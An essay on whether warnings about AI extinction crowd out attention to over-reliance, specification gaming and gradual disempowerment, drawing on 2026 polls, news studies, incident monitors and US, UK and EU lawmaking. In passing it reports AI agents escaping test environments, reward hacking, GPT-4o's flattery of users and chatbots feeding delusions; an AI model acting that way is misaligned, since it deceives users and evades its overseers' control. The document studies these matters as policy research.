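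Most people seem to have accepted the warnings as sincere while distrusting the executives who gave them. Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were raising existential risk as a marketing stunt. Yet 74% in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. If the executives hoped talk of extinction would weaken support for regulation, it had not done so by the end of September.

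### Ratings, choices and open questions

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and asked them to rate several goals for government separately. Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. At least six in ten must have rated both goals that highly, so most Americans had both concerns.

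Results look quite different when a poll forces people to choose between similar concerns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports a poll that asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. Someone who cares a great deal about both still has to pick one, so this format can make one fear appear to crowd out the other. Suppose a woman rates her worry about job losses at 7 out of 10 and her worry about rogue machines at 5. After a month of alarming news, she rates them 8 and 9. She is more worried about jobs than before, but in a forced choice she would now pick rogue machines, and a poll full of people like her would show a collapse in concern about jobs.

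Rankings can mislead in the same way. Asking people to rate each goal separately avoids the problem, but then a person can rate eight goals as very important when a government has time for only two.

Open questions let people name their concerns without choosing from a list, so they come closest to measuring attention. Interviews with a few people who took the AP-NORC poll give an idea of the answers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job, and pictured self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate. He then brought up *Terminator*. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, wasn't much troubled by the speed of AI development, but worried that people would overuse AI and become lazy because they would no longer have to research things themselves. A handful of interviews can't show how common such answers are. Answers to open questions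 also change with the news, since people tend to name whatever they have heard about most recently.

### Small changes in wording

Comparing results from different pollsters can suggest different trends. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. An Economist/YouGov poll cited in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in late September. The September figure would suggest that the warnings had changed nothing if compared with February's, but might suggest that they had reassured people if compared with May's.

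The answer options matter as much as the date. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while 99% of AP-NORC's respondents chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". Excluding Pew's unsure respondents, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Using that figure changes a one-point rise by September into an 11-point fall. Neither calculation measures change reliably, because nobody knows how the unsure respondents would have answered if pressed.

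Two polls by the same firm can give different results because they ask different questions. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought its impact was positive, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Three weeks later, in a poll Ipsos ran with ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% considered AI bad for society. An 18-point rise in three weeks would be extraordinary, so the different questions are a likelier explanation than a sudden change in opinion.

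Answers to questions about daily life vary too. In Quinnipiac's March poll, "more harm than good" led by 21 points. A Fox News poll in April asked voters whether AI helped or hurt various things. "Hurts" led by only 5 points for people's daily lives but by 50 points for privacy, as Balara reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026). A pollster who wanted to show that people worry about AI in their own lives could get a much stronger result by asking about their privacy.

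"Concern about jobs" covers several beliefs. Before the surge, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work feared for their own job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on 9 June, 53% worried about jobs in their household, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. A newspaper that compared the 70% from spring with an autumn figure for people's own jobs would report a large fall in concern even if opinions had not changed.

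Support for a pause depends on which other options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who favour a pause in one poll might have chosen a slowdown if the pollster had offered it.

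### What the polls ask about the quiet failures

The questions that pollsters repeated in the autumn were about daily life, society and jobs. None covered over-reliance, specification gaming or gradual disempowerment, so the answers can't show whether concern about these failures fell.

Some earlier surveys asked about concerns close to over-reliance. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University asked Americans how AI would change people by 2035. Respondents expected more harm than benefit to all 12 human capacities on its list, according to Elon University, with social and emotional intelligence among the worst affected. The wording may have encouraged dramatic answers by inviting people to think about "our human operating system, our essence". Asked about the overall effect on most people, 41% expected roughly equal good and bad changes, and only 25% expected mostly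 bad ones.

In 2025, about half of Americans also told Pew they expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common theme was the weakening of human skills and connections. Many people therefore think of over-reliance unprompted, though they call it laziness or lost skill rather than over-reliance. This counts against the claim that the problem is too dull to worry anyone. Repeating Pew's open question after September 2026 would be one of the better tests of crowding out, because it could show whether fears of rogue machines had replaced these answers.

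Other questions measure trust, which is related to over-reliance but different from fear of it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, although 51% had used AI to research topics that interested them. 81% would want both a person and an AI tool involved in reading medical scans, even if the tool had proved more accurate than a person. CBS News (2026) found in March that people who would not let AI manage their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it for analysis. Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026) reported in April that respondents were sceptical about AI's effect on students' ability to learn.

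Distrusting AI doesn't protect people from relying on it too much. A person may tell a pollster that chatbots are often wrong and then copy an answer without checking it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. In the report, Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI appears to raise people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". If so, the heaviest users may be the most likely to rely on AI too much and the least likely to say this worries them. Chapman's survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less.

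Fear of gradual disempowerment is harder to find in the polls. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. 78% said yes to replacing human workers, and the same share said yes to gaining more power for themselves. Both answers concern people losing influence, but they attribute it to companies' intentions, which are not a necessary part of Kulveit's theory. The AP-NORC question about keeping AI "under human control" could also cover gradual disempowerment. One respondent might be thinking of a killer robot and another of a welfare office where nobody can overrule the software. Their answers are counted together, so a rise in that figure would not show which danger had become more worrying.

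Polls cover specification gaming least directly. The closest question is in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), where 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would "have unintended outcomes that are harmful". That wording is broad enough to include a chemical spill or a surge in electricity bills, as well as a system that meets its target in a way its designers didn't intend.

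If pollsters seldom ask about a type of AI failure, journalists have few figures to report and politicians have little evidence that voters care about it. This could keep the failure off the agenda even if many people would say it worried them. But the lack of questions doesn't show that the public is indifferent, or that fear of rogue machines is why pollsters seldom ask.

### Why a change in the polls does not identify a cause

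Even when two polls use identical questions, we can't separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of everything else that happened between them. Quinnipiac first polled in March, when opinion was already turning against data centres. By its second poll, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections, and job seekers were finding that few companies were hiring. Any of these could have raised concern about AI's present harms by, say, five points while extinction warnings lowered it by the same amount, leaving the figure unchanged.

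Journalists covering Amodei's call for a slowdown also discussed regulation, competition between companies and the reliability of their safeguards. If concern about misuse had risen, it might have been because fear of a rogue machine had spread to other dangers, or because journalists had mentioned misuse in the same reports.

A panel would question the same people each time, so a change in the results could not come from reaching a different mix of respondents. It would also let researchers compare people who followed the warnings about extinction with people who didn't. Suppose worry about biased decisions rose from 50% to 52% among those who followed the warnings and from 40% to 47% among everyone else. Worry would have risen in both groups, but by five percentage points less among those who followed the warnings, as expected if fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Gregersen and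 colleagues used the same logic to check whether worry about the climate had fallen most among the Norwegians who feared COVID-19 most.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has some of the data such a study needs. It surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Of these, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive one. Its second set of results covers June and July, which would show whether opinion was already changing before Coxon resigned. A later round could measure the change after September. But people who follow AI news differ from those who avoid it in age, education and politics, so the two groups' opinions might have diverged that autumn even without any warnings.

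## Which AI risks the news covers

According to agenda-setting theory, news coverage affects which problems people think are important. Newspapers have limited space, so crowding out should be easier to find in their coverage than in people's worries. Studies of AI news show that journalists write little about over-reliance and, at least until late 2024, wrote little about extinction either.

### Seven kinds of risk in six countries

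Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched a database of world news for 40 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "deepfake". After removing press releases and news aggregators, they had 178,172 web addresses, but because of paywalls and dead links they could get the text of only 31,252 articles. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that 12,385 of these described a harm or risk from AI. Nearly two-thirds of those 12,385 articles were American.

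GPT-4o summarised each harm in one sentence and assigned each of the 36,793 summaries to one of seven domains. The domains come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. An article about both deepfakes and lost jobs counts in two domains, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Domain | Articles | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4,477 | 36.1% |
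| Malicious actors and misuse | 4,099 | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 2,494 | 20.1% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 2,366 | 19.1% |
| Misinformation | 2,359 | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 14.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | 1,150 | 9.3% |

The human-computer interaction domain, which covers over-reliance and the loss of human agency, received the least coverage in all six countries, from about 6% of articles in Israel to 11% in Britain. There were more than three times as many articles about misuse and nearly four times as many about socioeconomic harm.

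The domain also includes people who grow emotionally dependent on chatbots, so there must have been even less coverage of institutions that trust AI too much. American outlets on the left wrote about doctors accepting an AI system's output "without sufficient scrutiny", while those on the right were more concerned that AI would weaken human relationships and make people lonelier.

Gradual disempowerment is spread across domains. Handing important decisions to AI belongs under human-computer interaction, but lost jobs, concentrated power and the falling value of human work belong under socioeconomic harm, the domain with the most coverage. Journalists therefore report plenty of the early steps in Kulveit's theory, but they can cover layoffs at a call centre without asking what happens to a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work.

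### How accurate the 9.3% is

The researchers checked GPT-4o's choices against their own for 300 summaries and reported the results as F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's choices for a domain that were right, with recall, the share of the domain's true examples that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o averaged 0.90 out of a possible 1 across the seven domains. Its lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction.

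If precision and recall were both 0.76, the model missed about a quarter of the true examples and wrongly added about as many others, so its total is roughly right. But a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.63 also give an F1 of 0.76, and the true share for human-computer interaction would then be about 14% (9.3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.63). With the two values reversed, it would be about 6%. These figures are rough because the scores apply to summaries, not whole articles, and a sample of 300 probably contained few examples from the rarest domain. Even at 14%, human-computer interaction would rank slightly behind privacy and far behind misuse.

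A bigger problem may be that GPT-4o had to assign each summary to only one domain. Most stories about over-reliance are also about a machine's mistake. When lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented, a reader could reasonably call the harm misinformation, a system failure or over-reliance. Some of the articles in the misinformation domain therefore probably describe over-reliance too.

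The search terms may also have skewed the sample. "Deepfake", "facial recognition" and "weapons system" bring in stories about misuse and biased policing, even stories that barely mention AI in general. No term is specific to over-reliance, so stories about it had to be found through broader terms such as "chatbot".

### Neglect without evidence of crowding out

To say that journalists neglect a risk, we need some idea of how much coverage it deserves. In the documents behind the MIT repository, misinformation was the least common of the seven domains. It appeared in 46% of the documents, so human-computer interaction must have appeared in at least as many. In the news, misinformation had twice as much coverage as human-computer interaction. We should expect lower percentages in the news, because experts who classify risks try to list everything, whereas journalists mostly write about what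 has just happened. The difference in ranking is better evidence that journalists give over-reliance less attention than specialists do.

This gap does not show that attention to rogue machines caused the neglect. Allaham and colleagues combined 34 months of news into one total for each domain, so their figures don't show whether stories about over-reliance became less common when talk of extinction increased in spring 2023.

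Misuse and socioeconomic harm are more likely than rogue machines to have taken space from coverage of over-reliance, if any topic did, because they filled many more articles.

### Rogue machines and faulty chatbots in one domain

The domain for system failures covers more than rogue machines. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, AI with dangerous capabilities, AI that performs badly, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A story about a chatbot's arithmetic errors can count in the same domain as one about human extinction, so the domain's total doesn't show how much coverage rogue machines received.

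This domain also includes reward hacking, or specification gaming, as one way an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goals. The total therefore combines fear of rogue machines with one of the failures that this fear supposedly draws attention away from.

American outlets covered different kinds of AI system failure depending on their politics. Those on the left concentrated on weak performance, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while those on the right concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Two newspapers could therefore devote the same share of their AI coverage to system failures, yet leave one readership worried that AI performs poorly and the other that it is too capable.

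If a quarter of the domain's 2,366 articles concerned rogue machines, that would be about 590 articles, or 5% of the sample, half as many as human-computer interaction received. If three-quarters did, that would be about 1,775 articles, or 14%, well ahead of human-computer interaction. GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels perfectly for this domain in the sample of 300, but those labels cover the domain as a whole, so they don't show what share of its articles concerned rogue machines.

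### Existential risk in 27 countries

The same team had already counted existential risk separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used GPT-4o to sort the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published over the same 34 months. Just over half the articles covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and a third covered legal risks and rights violations. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%, or about 1,180 articles. That share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%.

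Another 14.2% of articles covered what the researchers call cognitive risks, which include over-reliance, harm to mental health and the loss of human creativity or contact. That is about twice the share for existential risk. The researchers concluded that the news dealt more with harms people could already see than with the dangers of superintelligence that public figures had emphasised. This is evidence against the complaint some critics made in 2023 that doomsday had taken over the conversation, although that year's warnings may have dominated the news for some weeks.

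The hand-coded part of the study gives critics more support. Two of the researchers read 1,060 randomly chosen summaries of harms, agreed on almost all of them, and labelled 38 as existential and 10 as over-reliance. By that measure, existential risk received almost four times as much attention as over-reliance. However, they put 57 others in a category for the misuse of AI in critical settings, including automated decisions and unreliable legal or military advice. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo would fit there, and so might Robodebt. The comparison therefore depends on how broadly over-reliance is defined. If all 57 counted, there would be 67 summaries about over-reliance and 38 about existential risk.

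GPT-4o was much less accurate at this task, with an average F1 of 0.60, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples they had identified. Its F1 for existential risk was 0.84. Its mistakes in that category were mostly false positives, which suggests the true share was nearer 6% than 7%. The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying error. The model still found 95% of the summaries the researchers had labelled existential, so it presumably relied on the category's name.

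These two studies used nearly the same search terms and the same database, months and model, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both also left out paywalled newspapers and everything not written in English.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Coverage from before the extinction debate can help show whether the news already neglected over-reliance on AI. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and the open letter calling for a pause. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand.

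The most common complaint, found in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Concerns about power and regulation appeared in 27%, and bias or inequality in 25%. Unforeseen risks, including AI as a runaway train, appeared in 9%. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five articles mentioned mass unemployment.

Over-reliance is not among the kinds of cost that appeared in at least 5% of articles. Coders may have recorded some examples under shortcomings or "other", and a story about clumsy software does give readers a reason not to trust it too much. Still, the absence of over-reliance from the list suggests that journalists were paying little attention to it when extinction was hardly in the news. That fits the theory of independent neglect better than it fits crowding out. The data cover only one early year in three newspapers, and the categories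 differ from those in the later studies, so comparing the two sets of figures would not measure what changed.

The study also suggests that some failures may get little coverage because of the sources reporters use. Of the 208 articles, 155 quoted someone from a company and eight quoted an activist. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. A company that sells diagnostic software has no reason to tell a newspaper that doctors are losing their skills, and the doctors may not have noticed. Over-reliance may get little coverage because few people who regularly talk to reporters have an interest in raising it.

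### What the incident databases count

Incident databases are more current than content analyses, which usually appear years after the news they describe. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news reports of harm or near harm, and combines reports of the same event into one record. It added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which drew on a Stanford University report. TIME noted in January 2026 that greater media attention accounts for part of the increase in such records.

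The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the database's records by type of risk. TIME reported that records of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022 and that incidents involving human-computer interaction were also rising, while misinformation and discrimination had declined in 2025. The distraction hypothesis would predict the decline in discrimination, but that decline came in the year before the great surge of extinction warnings, and the rapid growth of deepfake scams could explain it equally well. The rise in human-computer interaction incidents is the opposite of crowding out, though some of it reflects the new phenomenon of chatbots feeding people's delusions, which is a very different problem from a welfare office trusting its software.

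The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger monitor of AI incidents. Help Net Security reports that its monthly count was 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 over the preceding months. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Both rely on the news, so the tenfold difference shows how much these counts depend on what qualifies as an incident.

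The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor selects its entries from the news. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models read summaries of about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around 10. The monitor labels an event an "incident" if AI has already caused harm and a "hazard" if the event could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and then began relabelling older entries to match, so a jump in its counts around that date may be partly due to the new method.

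The number of entries has risen much faster than their share of AI news. In a January 2026 conference talk, OECD researchers described the share of AI-related events that involve incidents as stable (OECD 2026). The monitor's website, OECD's *AIM*, says that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Most of the growth in entries therefore seems to reflect growth in AI news overall.

A falling share would not mean that coverage of rogue machines had replaced coverage of other harms, because the total also includes stories about product launches, investments and new data centres. The monitor can record a warning about extinction as a hazard, so an increase in such warnings would raise the share.

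OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) looks at how attention moves between harms. It sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes have taken a growing share of coverage, some have come and gone, and some have taken a shrinking share, though not necessarily with fewer stories.

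### Two days in December

The OECD monitor listed eight incidents and eight hazards for 5 and 6 December 2026. In all eight incidents, people had used AI to do something wrong. For example, students at an Italian school made fake explicit images of their classmates, and a South Korean pupil cheated in exams with a hidden camera. None of the 16 entries was about over-reliance on AI. The closest was a hazard about humanoid robots, which mentioned Chinese proposals to prevent people from becoming too attached to them.

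One of the hazards was only a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could cause human extinction within years. Two others were warnings about Russian disinformation by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. One of those entries misspelled her name, so the software may have counted a single speech as two hazards.

Two days is far too short to establish a pattern, but these entries show that the count of "incidents and hazards" can rise because of more harm, more warnings or the same warning being recorded twice.

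### Harm without a date

A database built on events works well for a deepfake or a break-in, which happens on a particular day, but badly when a hospital's doctors gradually stop checking an AI tool's advice. Reporters have no event to write about, so no group of articles forms for the software to classify. The study of colonoscopies in Poland could have produced an entry, but only because researchers measured the loss of skill and published a paper. The database would miss any hospital where doctors lost the same skills but nobody measured the loss.

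The events of Robodebt were spread over five years. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A similar scandal today might therefore produce several entries during its court case and none during the years when the scheme was sending out false debt notices. Each entry would count as much as the one about the South Korean pupil's exam, however many people the scheme had harmed.

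Dates are also a problem in the AI Incident Database. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes 109 records added to the database between February and April 2026 and cautions that not all of them concern events from those months. A burst of new records can mean that editors caught up on old cases.

Specification gaming gets documented when it is as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days. A subtler case might never cause an event that anyone would report.

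Gradual disempowerment is the hardest risk to record. The OECD's definition of an incident requires an injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A minister who lets AI draft a bill causes none of these, nor does a company that automates one more department. By contrast, a speech about extinction has a speaker, a date and an obvious potential harm. The monitor therefore records talk about rogue machines more readily than the slow loss of human influence, and would do so even if newspapers never dropped one story for the other.

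The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports from the public. That should bring in more examples of over-reliance, such as lawyers fined for citing invented cases, but it would still leave out failures that nobody has complained about.

### The months after July 2026

None of these content analyses covers news after July 2026. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024, the study of American newspapers stops in June 2022, and the OECD published its paper on trends in February 2026. They all leave out the break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In December, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* observed that agents escaping from their test environments had "intensified discussions" of AI risk. That is plainly true, but it doesn't show how coverage of other failures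 changed.

The 7.2% figure for existential risk therefore no longer describes the news. Extinction probably made up far more of AI coverage in September 2026 than in the years before. If it ever crowds out other AI failures in newspapers, that autumn's coverage is where the effect should be visible.

A useful study would count weekly stories about each AI failure from spring 2026 to the end of the year, with separate categories for rogue machines and poor performance. It could also follow individual reporters. If technology reporters who covered Coxon's resignation wrote half as many stories about biased or over-trusted AI in the following two months as they had before, that would look like crowding out. But the newspaper's total might not have fallen if editors had meanwhile moved colleagues from other subjects to cover AI, as Steven Byrnes expects newspapers to do with a big story.

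## What governments and legislatures have acted on

American states have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes and chatbots but only a handful on catastrophic risk. If warnings of extinction crowded out attention to other AI problems, the effect would likely show up in lawmaking, because a bill that hasn't passed by the end of a session usually dies.

### How to measure a political agenda

Political scientists measure a government's priorities mainly by counting how often it takes up each subject. In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts American congressional hearings, bills and laws by subject so that researchers can follow each subject's share over time. Hearings show what legislators want to discuss, bills what at least one of them wants to do, and laws what a majority will accept. Researchers can sort the paragraphs of a summit declaration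 in the same way, although a declaration may mention bias only because one delegation insisted on it.

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited the "1,200" bills as evidence that companies faced fifty sets of rules. The Institute for Family Studies responded in *Patchwork or Consensus* that only 136 bills had passed by November 2025, and that 26 of those directly regulated AI companies.

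The total also depends on who is counting. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025, 15 more than MultiState does, so only counts by the same group can show a trend. Both counts give a short amendment on deepfakes the same weight as a law that affects a whole industry.

### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained in late 2023 that people kept asserting or denying the distraction hypothesis without checking it. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, funding, and the history of environmentalism.

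The main new policy was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. Grunewald reasoned that the order should have neglected other problems if concern about extinction had crowded them out, but it covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress from both parties had also introduced bills on workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. The Bletchley Park summit fitted the critics' view better, since three of its four discussions of risk were related to extinction. Grunewald thought this was weaker evidence than the executive order, because governments have more reason to meet about dangers that cross borders. The organisers had said that existing national and international processes were best suited to dealing with bias and misinformation.

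For searches, Grunewald used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and every other topic. Once the model accounts for that shared cause, any remaining link between extinction and another topic should be the effect of one on the other. Ten of his 14 estimates could not be distinguished from zero. In the other four, interest in extinction seemed to lower searches for copyright and AI ethics, and to raise searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The largest fall, for copyright, was 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 38th percentile. Grunewald admitted that the model was not accurate, because events it left out could have affected several topics at once.

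AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the extinction coverage of spring 2023 as before it. Their organisations were also still winning grants, though foundations can take months to change what they fund. Environmentalism offers less clear evidence on whether one concern crowds out another. Grunewald suspected that some conservationists do complain that climate campaigners distract from habitat loss, though people often say nobody does. He also noted that air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide and might have deserved more attention than it got. An air pollution expert he cited did not think climate change had been a distraction.

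Grunewald called each kind of evidence weak and concluded only that the evidence as a whole gave some reason to think extinction talk had not yet reduced attention or resources for present harms. He disclosed that his work was closer to the side that worries about extinction. President Trump revoked Biden's order, Grunewald's best policy example, in January 2025. Three more years of lawmaking now provide a better test of his conclusion.

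### What the states made law

Of the 144 state laws that MultiState counted for 2025, 67 restricted deepfakes. Only two, from California and New York, required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Swoboda and colleagues noticed a similar contrast in California's 2024 bills. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (March 2026) identified only one major federal law specifically about AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

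Companion chatbots, which hold long personal conversations with their users, drew the most legislative activity in 2026. By July, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills about them and enacted 14, Babwah Brennen found. The laws usually require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect children, respond to users in crisis, and keep chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). States also enacted at least six laws limiting health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Connecticut protected whistleblowers, and Illinois passed a bill that added yearly outside audits to the California and New York approach. By October, Illinois was the third state with a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

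In 2025, California and New York passed the first frontier AI laws and were also the only two states to pass companion chatbot laws. This is evidence against the idea that a legislature has to choose between the two kinds of risk. But both states have Democratic majorities that are inclined to regulate technology, so concern about one risk may not have caused concern about the other.

The number of laws passed may understate how much attention legislators gave to catastrophic risk. Few legislators will defend fake nude images, so a bill against them can pass quickly, while a single bill on frontier AI can occupy a committee for weeks. Counting the hours committees spent on each subject would be a better test of crowding out than counting laws.

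Among AI's present harms, legislatures have retreated most on biased decisions. Babwah Brennen describes the "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the leading law in 2024, then cut it back sharply before it had much effect. States also enacted slightly fewer AI laws overall, with 109 by 1 July compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states involved fell from 39 to 29.

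Federal pressure explains which AI subjects states legislated on better than fear of rogue machines does. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He said the federal government should leave state laws on some subjects alone, including child safety and data centres, and states passed many laws on both. Babwah Brennen warns that those subjects would have been popular anyway, and found no simple link between a state's party or broadband funding and whether it held back. The administration also opposed state laws on frontier models, so it was not favouring extinction risk over bias.

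### One law for both kinds of risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act shows how legislators can add rules on catastrophic risk to a law without removing what was already there. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and aimed it at uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. During 2023, when warnings of extinction were in the headlines, negotiators kept the rules on hiring and credit and added a requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks".

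In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, as part of a campaign to simplify regulation for business. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported the following spring that negotiators had reached a political agreement on modifying the Act before most of it took effect on 2 August 2026. Businesses' complaints about the cost of compliance explain the changes more directly than fear of superintelligence does.

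### Why Britain's institute dropped "safety"

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said it would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

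Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped bias from its remit in February 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. The distraction hypothesis predicts that government bodies will drop present harms, but fear of rogue machines is an unlikely cause in this case. The institute's remit included bias in November 2023, when extinction was a far more prominent concern. By February 2025 governments were moving away from the subject of extinction. That month's summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the next, in New Delhi, was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed the institute three days after Vance's speech.

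Ministers justified the change on grounds of national security and crime. They may also have wanted to please Washington, though they did not say so. Either motive could reduce the institute's work on bias, even without any fear of extinction. Some of the crimes on the new list are also present harms, so the institute shifted its attention from one set of present harms to another.

The institute continued to work on loss of control. On 29 November 2026 its director and research director warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that nobody knew how to ensure that an AI model "consistently acts as its developers intend". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also reports their warning that current safety techniques might not work on more capable systems.

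### Washington after the September warnings

On 23 September 2026, 15 days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system to the public. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as an ability to deceive people or modify their own functions (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

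Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of one campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but would not back the ban. In Downs's cycle, governments act near the peak of an alarm. Here the alarm led to a proposal within about two weeks, but not to a law.

Trump treated the subject as a contest with China. At the United Nations that week he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he said he preferred the word "superintelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests the White House saw advanced AI mainly as a matter of national security. A task force with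 that outlook may give little attention to either biased hiring or the gradual loss of human influence.

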